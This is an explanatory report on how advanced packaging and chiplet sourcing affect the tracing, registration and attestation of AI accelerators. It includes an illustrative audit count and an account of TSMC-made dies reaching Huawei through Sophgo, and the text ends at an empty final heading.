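# How advanced packaging and chiplet sourcing affect the tracing and on-chip verification of AI accelerators

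## What is inside an AI accelerator, and who makes each part?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known sellers are the American companies NVIDIA and AMD. An accelerator's computing circuits used to fit on one die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Newer accelerators hold several dies in one package, next to stacks of memory. Manufacturers join these parts using advanced packaging, a set of methods for placing dies side by side or stacking them, with very dense connections between them. A die designed to work with other dies in the same package is called a chiplet.

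The change came about because a lithography machine prints circuits through a mask called a reticle, and one exposure covers only a limited area of silicon. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives the die sizes of three successive NVIDIA generations as 815, 826 and 814 square millimetres, all close to that limit. NVIDIA joined two dies to make the next generation, Blackwell, which exceeds 1,600 square millimetres. Smaller dies also improve yield, because each is less likely to contain a defect.

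Governments care where accelerators go because training and running the most capable AI models takes large numbers of them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. Such restrictions are hard to enforce if nobody can find out where a unit ended up or whether its owner uses it as agreed. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that a February 2026 licence lets the company ship small amounts of its H200 accelerator to specific customers in China, but every unit must first pass an inspection in the United States. NVIDIA adds that licences can carry conditions on installation, maintenance and use. After delivery, someone has to check that those conditions are met, either by sending inspectors or by using hardware that can prove its identity and rough location remotely. Both methods depend on each accelerator being a distinct object with a known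 history.

### From wafer to server

NVIDIA and AMD design accelerators but own no factories. They rely on foundries, which are firms that manufacture other companies' designs. A foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. NVIDIA uses two foundries, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. One wafer holds a few dozen dies of the largest size.

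While the dies are still attached to each other, test equipment touches fine probes to each one and records which work. A saw then separates them. This test matters more for a package of many dies than for an ordinary chip, because one bad die can spoil a package of good ones. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023), a study of the packaging industry, ties the hoped-for gains in yield to the use of "known good dies". A die can count as good even if it has some defects. AMD explains in its white paper on the CDNA 3 architecture that each compute die in its MI300 series has 40 compute units but only 38 are active, which leaves two spare to allow for manufacturing defects.

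An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is sourced separately. The memory maker stacks several memory dies on a base die and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. The base die passes signals between the stack and the rest of the package. It contains logic circuits as well as wiring, so it could hold security hardware. NVIDIA buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, so Samsung supplies the company as both a foundry and a memory maker.

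A packaging plant joins the compute dies and memory stacks. The packager may be the foundry or an OSAT, an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company that packages dies from other firms' factories. These categories overlap, and *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* lists TSMC as both a foundry and an OSAT. TSMC's overview of its packaging services describes several dedicated plants that assemble, test and package dies. The whole unit undergoes a final test after packaging because joining the parts can damage dies that worked before.

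To work, the finished package needs a circuit board with a power supply and connections, and the board needs a server. NVIDIA hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for its final products. *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* (Smith and Alla, 2024) shows eight MI300X accelerators on one industry-standard board, which fits into servers from Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and Super Micro.

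NVIDIA's larger systems add more levels of assembly. A GB200 "superchip" consists of two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace central processor (CPU). Two superchips make a compute tray, and an NVL72 rack contains 72 Blackwell GPUs, 36 Grace CPUs and 18 switch chips that connect the GPUs. With two compute dies and eight memory stacks per GPU, the rack holds 144 compute dies and 576 memory stacks. A buyer may count the rack as one machine, while an exporter who counts GPUs would record 72.

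### Ways of joining dies

The most common way to package an accelerator is to place its dies side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries signals between them. This is called 2.5D packaging. TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), named for the order of the steps that WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* describes. The packager uses tiny solder contacts called microbumps to bond the dies to a silicon interposer that is still part of a wafer. It then thins the wafer from the back to expose the ends of the through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires. Larger solder bumps are added to those ends, and the wafer is sawn into separate assemblies. Finally, each assembly is mounted on a substrate, which connects the package to a circuit board.

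An interposer can be passive, containing only wiring, or active, with circuits of its own. It can also come from a different source than the chips on top of it. AnandTech's 2020 article *3DFabric* describes an ordinary GPU in which one company makes the GPU die, another makes the HBM, and the silicon interposer can come from a third source.

Silicon interposers are limited in size. According to TSMC's *CoWoS* page, the standard form, CoWoS-S, reaches about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the reticle area. For larger packages, TSMC recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. CoWoS-L uses a moulded interposer with small silicon bridges embedded wherever two neighbouring dies need especially dense wiring. TSMC can use the same bridge in several products. A full list of the silicon in a CoWoS-L package has to include these bridges, which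 are hidden beneath the main dies.

Intel also uses bridges. For its EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), it makes the bridge separately and sets it into a cavity in the substrate, so no interposer has to extend under the whole assembly. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* cites lower cost as the advantage of bridges over a full interposer.

Dies can also be stacked on top of each other, which is called 3D packaging. Intel's Foveros stacks dies with different functions and connects them with microbumps and through-silicon vias. TSMC's SoIC (system on integrated chips) can use hybrid bonding, which fuses the metal contacts of two dies without solder. TSMC classes SoIC as front-end work, meaning work done in a wafer factory, and CoWoS as back-end work. According to TSMC's 2024 annual report, a SoIC stack can then go into a CoWoS package as if it were a single chip. Whoever handles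 the stack at that later stage receives one object that already contains several dies.

### Three accelerators compared

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 has a single compute die. Blackwell has two, and AMD's MI300X stacks its compute dies on other dies. The counts and processes in the table come mostly from the makers' own documents, which give less detail about packaging. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU detailed* reports that the H100 uses CoWoS. The claim that Blackwell uses CoWoS-L comes from *Blackwell (microarchitecture)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, but it is consistent with TSMC's statement that volume production of CoWoS-L began in 2024. The evidence for the MI300X is better because it comes from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart. Its *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* finds SoIC bonding above a CoWoS interposer.

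| | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA Blackwell | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 (TSMC, 4N process) | 2 (TSMC, 4NP process) | 8 (TSMC, 5 nm process) |
| Separate input/output dies | None | None | 4 (TSMC, 6 nm process) |
| Memory | 6 sites for HBM3 stacks | 8 sites for HBM3e stacks | 8 HBM3 stacks |
| Memory maker | SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung; NVIDIA gives no split by product | SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung; NVIDIA gives no split by product | Not named by Smith and Alla |
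| Transistors | Over 80 billion | Over 208 billion | 153 billion |
| Packager and method | TSMC, CoWoS | TSMC, CoWoS-L | TSMC, SoIC and then CoWoS |
| Main sources | Tirumala and Wong; NVIDIA; TweakTown | Tirumala and Wong; NVIDIA; *Blackwell (microarchitecture)* | AMD; Smith and Alla; TechInsights |

The H100 has six memory sites alongside its one die, but the common 80-gigabyte version has only five stacks in use, according to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, an independent set of slides. A Blackwell has two dies, which exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for NVIDIA to present them to software as one GPU.

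The MI300X has four input/output (I/O) dies, each of which sits beneath two compute dies and links them to memory and to the outside world, for a total of twelve logic dies. Most of the dies in the package are memory. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024), a set of conference slides, gives the height of each memory stack as twelve dies. The eight stacks therefore hold 96 memory dies, and adding eight base dies and the twelve logic dies brings the total to 116, not counting the interposer. NVIDIA's newer Rubin processor has a similar number. The Indian Express describes it as two large dies with eight memory stacks of twelve chips each.

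A die's design also doesn't determine which product it will end up in. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies, while its sister product, the MI300A, has six and uses the freed space for three CPU dies. In the later MI350 series, AMD kept eight compute dies but cut the I/O dies from four to two. A list of expected contents therefore has to be specific to the product and generation.

### Root of trust and attestation

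The root of trust is the small piece of hardware that holds a secret unique to the device, usually a cryptographic key. All the device's other security claims depend on it. The secret is much harder to copy than the serial number that an inspector can read on the package. Typically, the secret key stays inside the silicon, and the manufacturer publishes or certifies a matching public key. Other people can use the public key to check the device's signatures, but not to produce them.

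Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or state. It usually begins when a remote party, the verifier, sends the device a random number. The device measures its firmware, the code that controls the hardware, by computing a short digital fingerprint of it. It then uses its secret key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. A recording of an old answer fails because the random number is new each time. A successful check shows that a device with the right key answered just now, and which firmware it reported. It does not show where the device is or what else is in the package.

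Smith and Alla list SPDM attestation among the security features of the MI300X platform. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard that lets one component request firmware measurements and proof of identity from another. Smith and Alla do not state which of the accelerator's twelve logic dies holds the attestation key.

A signature from an MI300X comes from a circuit in one die and directly shows only that this die has the key. To conclude anything about the other eleven logic dies or the memory, the verifier needs further evidence, such as checks the dies perform on each other or a manufacturer's record of which dies went into which package. This limit would hardly matter with an H100, because the key can sit in the same die that does all the computing. AMD does not state the limit in its descriptions of the MI300X; it is an inference from how signatures work and how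 the package is built.

### Where packaging happens in late 2026

TSMC makes the compute dies of all three accelerators in the table and also packages them. The analyst Handel Jones, cited by The Indian Express, puts TSMC's share of all advanced packaging at about 95%. In DIGITIMES Asia's *Advanced packaging emerges as AI's next performance frontier* (2025), the analyst Tony Huang estimates that Taiwanese companies together had 77% of the market for packaging data-centre AI chips in 2024, or 90% excluding the assembly of HBM, which takes place mainly in South Korea. TSMC's share cannot be larger than that of all Taiwanese companies combined, so Jones must be using a narrower definition or a later year.

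The United States now makes advanced wafers but cannot yet package the chips made from them. TSMC has a large factory in Arizona but does not plan to use CoWoS there until 2028 or 2029. Until then, The Indian Express reports, any chips from the factory must go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American OSAT, is building a site in Arizona and expects to take over some packaging work for TSMC under a ten-year agreement. The US accounts for around 3% of all chip packaging.

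Demand exceeds TSMC's capacity. Jones estimated the shortfall in CoWoS at about 30%, and designers have started to look for other packagers. A syndicated report published by NDTV in autumn 2026 cites one unnamed executive as saying that NVIDIA is providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS capacity at Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), part of the Taiwanese group ASE. NVIDIA did not respond, and ASE declined to comment. AMD has announced more than $10 billion of investment in Taiwan's chip industry, including partnerships on advanced packaging with ASE, SPIL and a smaller Taiwanese firm, Powertech. Most of this overflow capacity is therefore still in Taiwan, but more companies will handle the dies, and two accelerators of the same model may in future come from different packagers.

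A designer can also have different products packaged in different countries. Wilcox (2026) notes in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* that TSMC packages the MI300X, while AMD sends work for its main processor lines to plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. AMD owned both plants until 2016, when it sold 85% of them to affiliates of the Chinese packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics. It still bought $1.5 billion of services and goods from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025. China is also building its own supply chain. Huang names SMIC as the foundry, CXMT as the memory supplier and SJ Semi as the supplier of CoWoS-type packaging.

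A single AI accelerator can have several manufacturers in different countries. For example, TSMC might make the compute dies of an NVIDIA accelerator in Arizona, while SK Hynix supplies memory that was probably stacked in South Korea. Packaging takes place in Taiwan, and a contract manufacturer, possibly in yet another country, mounts the result on a board. The product carries NVIDIA's name, although NVIDIA manufactured none of it. It is also hard to say when the accelerator came into existence. After the wafer test, there is a working die without memory. Packaging adds the memory, but the unit may fail its final test, and a unit that passes still needs a board before it can run anything. A government that wants to register every accelerator has to pick one of these points as the start of its record, and a die that went missing earlier will not appear in it.

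## How is a single die followed from the wafer into a finished accelerator?

When a chip fails, its maker wants to know which wafer, machine or material caused the fault. Foundries and packagers therefore keep detailed production records, starting long before an accelerator exists. These records contain much of what a government would need to follow an accelerator's parts, although companies did not design them to detect smuggling.

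### From wafer map to server

Tracing starts with the wafer, which the foundry marks by laser with an identifier, typically 18 characters long. Test equipment probes the dies and stores each result with the die's column and row. This produces a wafer map, a grid that gives every die a bin code, such as pass, fail or a quality grade.

During the same test, the equipment usually writes an electronic chip ID (ECID) into each logic die. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability*, an ECID contains the lot (the batch of wafers), the wafer number, the die's position and the test program. It is stored in fuses, tiny links that a current can break but not repair. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that an attacker could corrupt an ECID by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to an arbitrary value without opening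 the package and rebuilding the circuit. But the ECID is not secret, so a fake device could report a copied one. Cryptographic identities address this weakness. Some use physical unclonable functions (PUFs), which derive a key from random variation in the silicon.

After sawing, a machine uses the map to pick out the good dies. Siemens' *Single Device Tracking* describes two ways to keep track of them. The factory can read a serial number from the die at each step, or it can record every move, such as from position (x, y) on wafer 123 to position (p, q) on strip ABC. A complete record of moves identifies the die even if nobody reads a number from it. PDF Solutions' *AssemblyOps Datasheet 2026* (2026) advertises software that follows dies into packages this way, without ECIDs.

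The assembly record links the dies to a package. At Amkor, each substrate arrives with a small square code that gives its lot number and its original position on a larger panel. A camera reads the code at every stage, and the system stores it with the machine and process used. A laser then marks a new code on the outside of the package, and Amkor links the two codes. According to Amkor's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019), the outer code can be traced to the wafer, the die's position on it, the substrate and the equipment.

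An accelerator needs a longer record than a chip with one die. For NVIDIA's Blackwell, a complete record would link one package serial number to two compute dies, eight memory stacks and an interposer with its bridges. With TSMC's CoWoS process, the record must also cover two moves, first onto the interposer wafer and then onto the substrate. The package has power at final test, so test equipment can reread the ECIDs and look up each die's earlier results.

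A contract manufacturer can then link the package's number to a circuit board, and the board to a server's serial number. Slides from CALCE's *Tracking and Traceability Session* describe this method for electronics in general. The seller's invoice links the server to its first customer. If that customer resells the server, the factory's records don't change.

### What the standards record

SEMI (2005), the trade association of the chip equipment and materials industry, first published its E142 standard for substrate mapping two decades ago. The standard gives factory machines a common format for maps of substrates, a term that here covers wafers, frames, strips and trays, not only the base of a package. The documentation of Critical Manufacturing, a factory-software company, lists four kinds of map. One holds bin codes, another gives each position a device ID, and a third stores measurements.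 The fourth, the transfer map, records the position each die left and the one it went to, which makes it possible to trace a die by position alone. Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that the E142 model can describe anything from a wafer to a multi-die package or a finished system.

E142 is most useful inside a factory. For tracing between companies, SEMI (2019) published T23, which gives each device a unique ID that stays with it from manufacture to the final system. T23 covers packages with several dies, and the ID can be an ECID or a printed code. Two older standards are narrower. T19 (SEMI, 2011) covers the marking of devices, including bare dies, and T17 (SEMI, 2006) sets a format for die trace data.

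A T23 identifier is designed to carry very little information. SEMI's *Single Device Traceability Task Force* explains that the ID should not reveal what the device is, its lot number or how many devices the company shipped. A customer who wants to trace a faulty package sends its ID to the packager, which returns a manufacturing report with the IDs of the dies inside. The customer then asks each foundry about the dies it made. Every request relies on a business relationship and a confidentiality agreement between the two companies. A government inspector has neither, so they would need a law, a licence condition or a treaty to get access.

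T23 is also a commercial standard, which buyers can require in purchase orders. It identifies a device but does not show who has held it. SEMI began drafting a standard for recording the chain of custody, Document 6504, but Huntley reports that SEMI decided to build consensus with industry and other standards bodies first.

### Where the chain weakens

A packager may choose dies from several wafers or lots so that their performance matches. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging Traceability And Root Cause Analysis* reports that the link between wafer, die and package is sometimes lost at this step. The article promotes tracing software from yieldWerx, which has a reason to stress the problem, but SEMI describes a related one. *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) explains that wafer-test equipment often numbers dies differently from E142. An assembly machine has only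 the E142 coordinates, so the test results may not match the die it picks up. SEMI planned to vote in August and September 2026 on an addition that would translate between the two numbering systems.

Bare dies are hard to inspect because an ECID can be read only when the die has power, a limit that Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps in the IC Supply Chain* notes for embedded identifiers in general. An inspector would need probes and the right test program to identify a tray of unmarked dies. The inspector could read a label on the tray much more easily, but the label is also easier to swap.

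Some parts, such as passive interposers, probably have no electronic ID because they lack the fuses and readout circuits that an ECID needs. The factory can still track an interposer by its position or a visible mark, but neither is much use to an inspector once other parts cover it. Losing track of an interposer matters less than losing track of a compute die, because an interposer cannot run AI software. Interposers are mainly useful to an auditor as another way to count packages.

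The packager receives HBM as a finished stack and can record an ID for it, but under SEMI's procedure only the supplier has the history of the parts inside. Therefore, only the memory maker could trace the individual memory dies, which are most of the dies in a package such as AMD's MI300X. An auditor who only wants to count accelerators can treat each stack as one part, but someone looking for a tampered base die would need the memory maker's help.

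Failed packages complicate tracing because they contain dies that had already passed their tests. Synopsys' *Production Test of System-in-Package with Die-to-Die PHY IP* calculates that if four dies each have a 90% chance of working, only about 65% of packages will work even with perfect assembly. Testing dies before assembly reduces these losses but does not eliminate them. A failed package and a stolen one can look the same in the records unless the scrapped unit is still available to examine. Rework can also make a record wrong if a technician replaces a part but the system keeps the old ID.

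No single company holds a die's whole history, and each company involved has reasons to hide its part. Yield affects costs and prices, so foundries and packagers treat it as a trade secret. SEMI describes "quite justifiable paranoia" about such data. Records may also disappear before a dispute arises. Amkor keeps unit-level data for at least 15 years for car-industry customers, but only five years for commercial ones.

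### An illustrative count

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 70% of the dies are good. That gives 42,000 good dies. With two compute dies per accelerator, a packager can make at most 21,000 accelerators.

Some packages will fail, and in this example each percentage point of packaging loss amounts to 210 accelerators, or 420 good dies. If the packager reports a 3% loss when the true figure is 2%, 210 working accelerators can leave the plant without appearing in the accounts. Public figures are too imprecise to resolve a difference this small. TSMC puts the yield of its large CoWoS packages at more than 98%, and as high as 99% in some cases, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), and the difference between those two yields also amounts to 210 accelerators.

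For comparison, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Even if each missing accelerator were as powerful as one H100, 210 of them would have about 13 times the computing power of that threshold.

False results at wafer test could hide even more diversion. Each percentage point of die yield is 600 dies, enough for 300 accelerators, so a foundry that reported 69% good dies instead of 70% could divert more than a packager that overstated losses by one point. Whether a die counts as bad also depends on the product. AMD sells dies with some compute units switched off, so a die that fails the standard for one product may still be able to run AI software.

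An auditor would close the gap by accounting for every good die:

*good dies = dies in shipped accelerators + dies in unsold accelerators + dies in failed packages + loose dies*

Here, loose dies include those still waiting on the production line and those scrapped before packaging. Suppose the packager has shipped 20,000 accelerators, has 400 in stock and can show 300 failed packages. Together these contain 41,400 compute dies, two in each. If the auditor finds another 500 loose dies, the total comes to 41,900, leaving 100 dies missing, enough for 50 accelerators.

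To do this, the auditor needs several kinds of evidence:

- The number and identifiers of the wafers, with the original test measurements as well as the bin codes. The codes alone would not reveal good dies that the foundry had labelled as failures.
- The assembly records and final test results, so that each good die appears once and only once.
- Access to the stock and the scrap. The auditor should see failed parts before their destruction and watch it happen.
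- A random sample of finished accelerators, whose ECIDs the auditor can compare with the assembly records.

An auditor also has to account for the time between production and sale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates accelerator production, and its dataset *AI Chip Components* assumes that logic dies are finished about ten weeks before an accelerator is sold and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. An auditor who compares this month's wafers with this month's sales would therefore find large differences even at an honest company.

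Purchases from other suppliers provide another check. If each accelerator uses eight memory stacks, the 20,700 packages in the example need 165,600 stacks. A much larger delivery from the memory makers would need an explanation. The check would fail if the hidden accelerators used memory that was also missing from the records.

Outsiders can make only rough versions of these calculations. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. For 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, Epoch's quarterly figures were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. In the example, a 4% error would amount to 840 accelerators. Such estimates can reveal large-scale diversion, but accounting for a few hundred units requires access to the companies' records.

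### Chip registries

A chip registry would list accelerators and their owners. Asterisk's essay *How We Can Regulate AI* (2023) proposed building one on the numbers manufacturers already give their chips. It would record every change of owner and include damaged and retired chips. The Next Web (2024) described a similar plan for an international registry, in which producers and sellers would report every transfer and auditors would check the records regularly.

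The 2025 draft treaty would require each register to list the location, type, quantity and any available unique identifiers of the AI chips in monitored groups. Countries would have to announce transfers at least 14 days ahead. A broken or surplus chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. This rule would help account for packaging losses if it also covered dies and failed packages.

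Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, six included production tracking, and only three included inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, a registry has to rely on the production figures companies choose to report. Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracking each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. They think this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts.

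Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. A narrow supply chain is also easier to watch than every building that might contain servers.

Where registration begins determines what a registry can miss. The table applies three possible starting points to the illustrative count.

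| Start of registration | Entries | What can go missing first |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | 42,000 good dies | Good dies that the foundry labelled as failures |
| Final test of the package | At most 21,000 accelerators | Any die that left before or during packaging |
| Installation in a server | At most 2,625 servers with eight accelerators each | Dies, and accelerators sold separately |

Tracing is simpler when it starts later. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, Convergence Analysis argues that the United States could enforce manufacturing registration through only two or three American companies, because NVIDIA and AMD sell most high-end AI chips. Tracking resales abroad would be harder because the US has no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a transfer between themselves, and Convergence Analysis expects allies to object if the US tries.

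Registering dies only at the package stage would leave out a large stock of them. Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of the units in NVIDIA's unfinished inventory have not yet reached packaging. Registering at this stage would also have missed the dies that TSMC made for the Chinese designer Sophgo, which reportedly ended up in Huawei accelerators. It would therefore be better to register each die at the wafer test and add a second entry when several dies become one accelerator. The registry would need the assembly record to connect the two entries. Otherwise it would count a Blackwell as two loose dies and an accelerator.

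Foundries would probably resist, since a full list of dies reveals their yields. Cankaya proposes a way to protect the records from tampering without publishing them. TSMC would turn each chip's record into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and combine the hashes in pairs until only one remained, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. After each batch, TSMC would publish the final hash but not the batch's size. If anyone later changed or deleted a record, the archive would no longer match the published hash.

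The method protects a record only after it is published. It cannot show that TSMC entered every die honestly, or where any die went afterwards. Cankaya considers fraud from the start unlikely, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. Cankaya infers from common industry practice that TSMC has such an archive, but TSMC has not confirmed it.

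An archive like this could help with chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. A registry of new production would not help find the rest, but old ECID records could at least show which chips exist.

### Do several dies make tracing easier or harder?

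The argument that multi-die packages make tracing easier rests on quality control. Losing a package with many dies is expensive, so manufacturers have a strong reason to know where each die came from. PDF Solutions' *Provenance is not Optional* argues that ECIDs "are not enough" for such packages, and the company offers software that links each package to every die inside it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Need for Traceability in Auto Chips*, a supplier promises customers that they can trace a module back to wafer test within seconds. A registry could use such systems instead of building its own. Multi-die packages also give an auditor more parts to count, and a smuggler would have to keep the figures for compute dies, memory and interposers consistent.

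But each additional die adds a record that can be wrong or missing. Siemens reports that most manufacturers cannot track individual devices without slowing production. Siemens, PDF Solutions and yieldWerx all sell tracking software, so their accounts of the problem and its remedy deserve some caution. The old practice of sending employees to watch a production run and account for every sealed crate also becomes "completely unwieldy" with several dies from several sources, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The chip maker Infineon estimated in 2020 that final programming and testing in secure, isolated rooms would raise the cost of a $2 microcontroller to $5, though the increase would presumably be a much smaller share of an accelerator's price.

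On balance, using several dies in an accelerator makes tracing easier when the companies are honest and share their records. If a company is dishonest, whether tracing is easier depends on who keeps the records. When TSMC both makes and packages the compute dies, they never change hands, but TSMC alone records how many good dies it made and how many it used. If a separate company such as SPIL packages them, an auditor can compare the foundry's deliveries with the packager's receipts, but someone could divert dies in transit.

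## Where can dies and memory leave the recorded chain before packaging?

A manufacturer can hide dies by reporting false yields, but dies can also leave the recorded chain through an ordinary sale. Once a foundry delivers dies to a customer who will package them elsewhere, it no longer controls where they go. If the customer resells them, the foundry's records stay accurate but no longer show who has the dies. In the largest known case, the Chinese electronics company Huawei obtained millions of dies that TSMC had made for a different customer.

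### How the dies reached Huawei

Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators. TSMC made their compute dies until 2020, when the US Commerce Department changed its export rules to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries. TSMC has repeatedly said that it has not supplied Huawei since September of that year.

Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, could still order from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes it as an ally of Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining hardware. Sophgo ordered dies made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process and, according to Bloomberg, did not disclose that it would resell them to Huawei.

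The sale came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC cut off a customer and informed the US and Taiwanese authorities. Taiwan's economic ministry, quoted in Fortune (2024), said shipments had stopped by 11 October. The ministry did not know the customer's name but described it as an "old client" whose contract predated the 2020 restrictions. A check of only new customers would therefore have missed it. The Korea Times (2024) noted at the time that neither the size of the orders nor any connection between the customer and Huawei was known.

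Reuters' sources soon said that Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in Huawei's 910B, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo After Chip Found* (2024). Sophgo issued a denial, and Huawei said it had not produced any chips via TSMC since the 2020 rule change. TSMC's own statement can be literally true, because its customer was Sophgo, but it does not cover what Sophgo did with the dies.

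According to a Reuters article republished by Claims Journal (2025), the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or better that could be used for AI. The United States later sanctioned Sophgo.

### How many dies, and how many accelerators?

The first public estimate came from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published in March 2025. The paper cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them.

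The higher figure of 2.9 million comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei had received more than that number and called the stock a "die bank". Bloomberg also uses the figure but credits SemiAnalysis, so its article is not independent confirmation.

Either number would mean a very large order. CSIS calculates that a wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would need at least 36,000 wafers. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die. TSMC sold the dies and presumably recorded the sale, so nobody had to steal them from a production line.

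Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, joins two 910B dies in one package with HBM. Huawei must therefore have received the dies loose or still on their wafers. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs were surviving packaging. The number of working accelerators is then:

*accelerators = dies ÷ 2 × share of packages that survive*

With 2.9 million dies, Huawei could attempt 1.45 million packages and, if 75% survive, get about 1.09 million working 910Cs. Each percentage point change in the survival rate changes that total by 14,500. The table shows the totals at other survival rates.

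| Share of packages that survive | From 2 million dies (CSIS) | From 2.9 million dies (Patel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600,000 | 870,000 |
| 75% (reported to CSIS) | 750,000 | 1.09 million |
| 80% (assumed by Epoch AI) | 800,000 | 1.16 million |
| 90% | 900,000 | 1.31 million |

The disagreement about the number of dies matters more than whether the rate is 75% or 80%. The 75% figure comes from unnamed sources and applies to a single point in time, and the rate may have risen as Huawei's packagers gained experience. Tom's Hardware also reports 75%, but it took the number from CSIS.

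The table assumes that every die worked and went into a 910C, but Huawei also used dies in 910Bs, which need one each. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together, the two years' units would contain at least 1.97 million dies. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used at least 2.6 million dies to make them.

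This total does not show which estimate of TSMC's contribution is right, because the Chinese foundry SMIC also made Ascend dies. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, SMIC could have made the other 600,000.

According to CSIS, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C has about 60% of an H100's performance when running a finished AI model, though it is unattractive for training. For running finished models, 1.09 million 910Cs would be equivalent to roughly 650,000 H100s.

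### Which foundry made the 910C's dies, and when?

As late as March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argued, in response to CSIS, that the 910C had nothing to do with TSMC. According to the article, SMIC made the dies for both the 910B and the 910C, the 910C had only one compute die, and TSMC had been tricked into making the die for the original Ascend 910 of 2019.

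TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of a 910C. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made their dies. The samples also contained HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. One sample had memory from Samsung and another had memory from SK Hynix, so the memory supplier varied between units of the same model.

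The teardown shows that some 910Cs contain TSMC dies, but not that all do. TechInsights could examine only a few units, and Patel and colleagues include both TSMC and SMIC dies in their production figures. An inspector therefore can't identify the foundry from the name "910C" and would need to open the package or see its assembly record.

The 910C's dies were probably made no later than October 2024. In its reply to the teardown, quoted in Bloomberg's full article, TSMC said the 910C appeared to use dies that TechInsights had "analyzed" in October 2024, not a more recent die or more advanced technology. It added that manufacturing and shipments of that chip had been halted since then. SemiWiki states that TSMC made the dies in October 2024, which appears to be a misreading of this reply.

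The earliest date is less certain. When the first TSMC die was found, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* suggested that Huawei might be using stock from before the 2020 restrictions, but doubted that the company could have saved enough dies for the more than half a million processors it was selling that year. The match with Sophgo's order makes old stock an unlikely source of most of the dies. Tom's Hardware later dated the diverted production to 2023 and 2024, while Epoch AI places the purchases in 2024.

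### Did TSMC pay a penalty?

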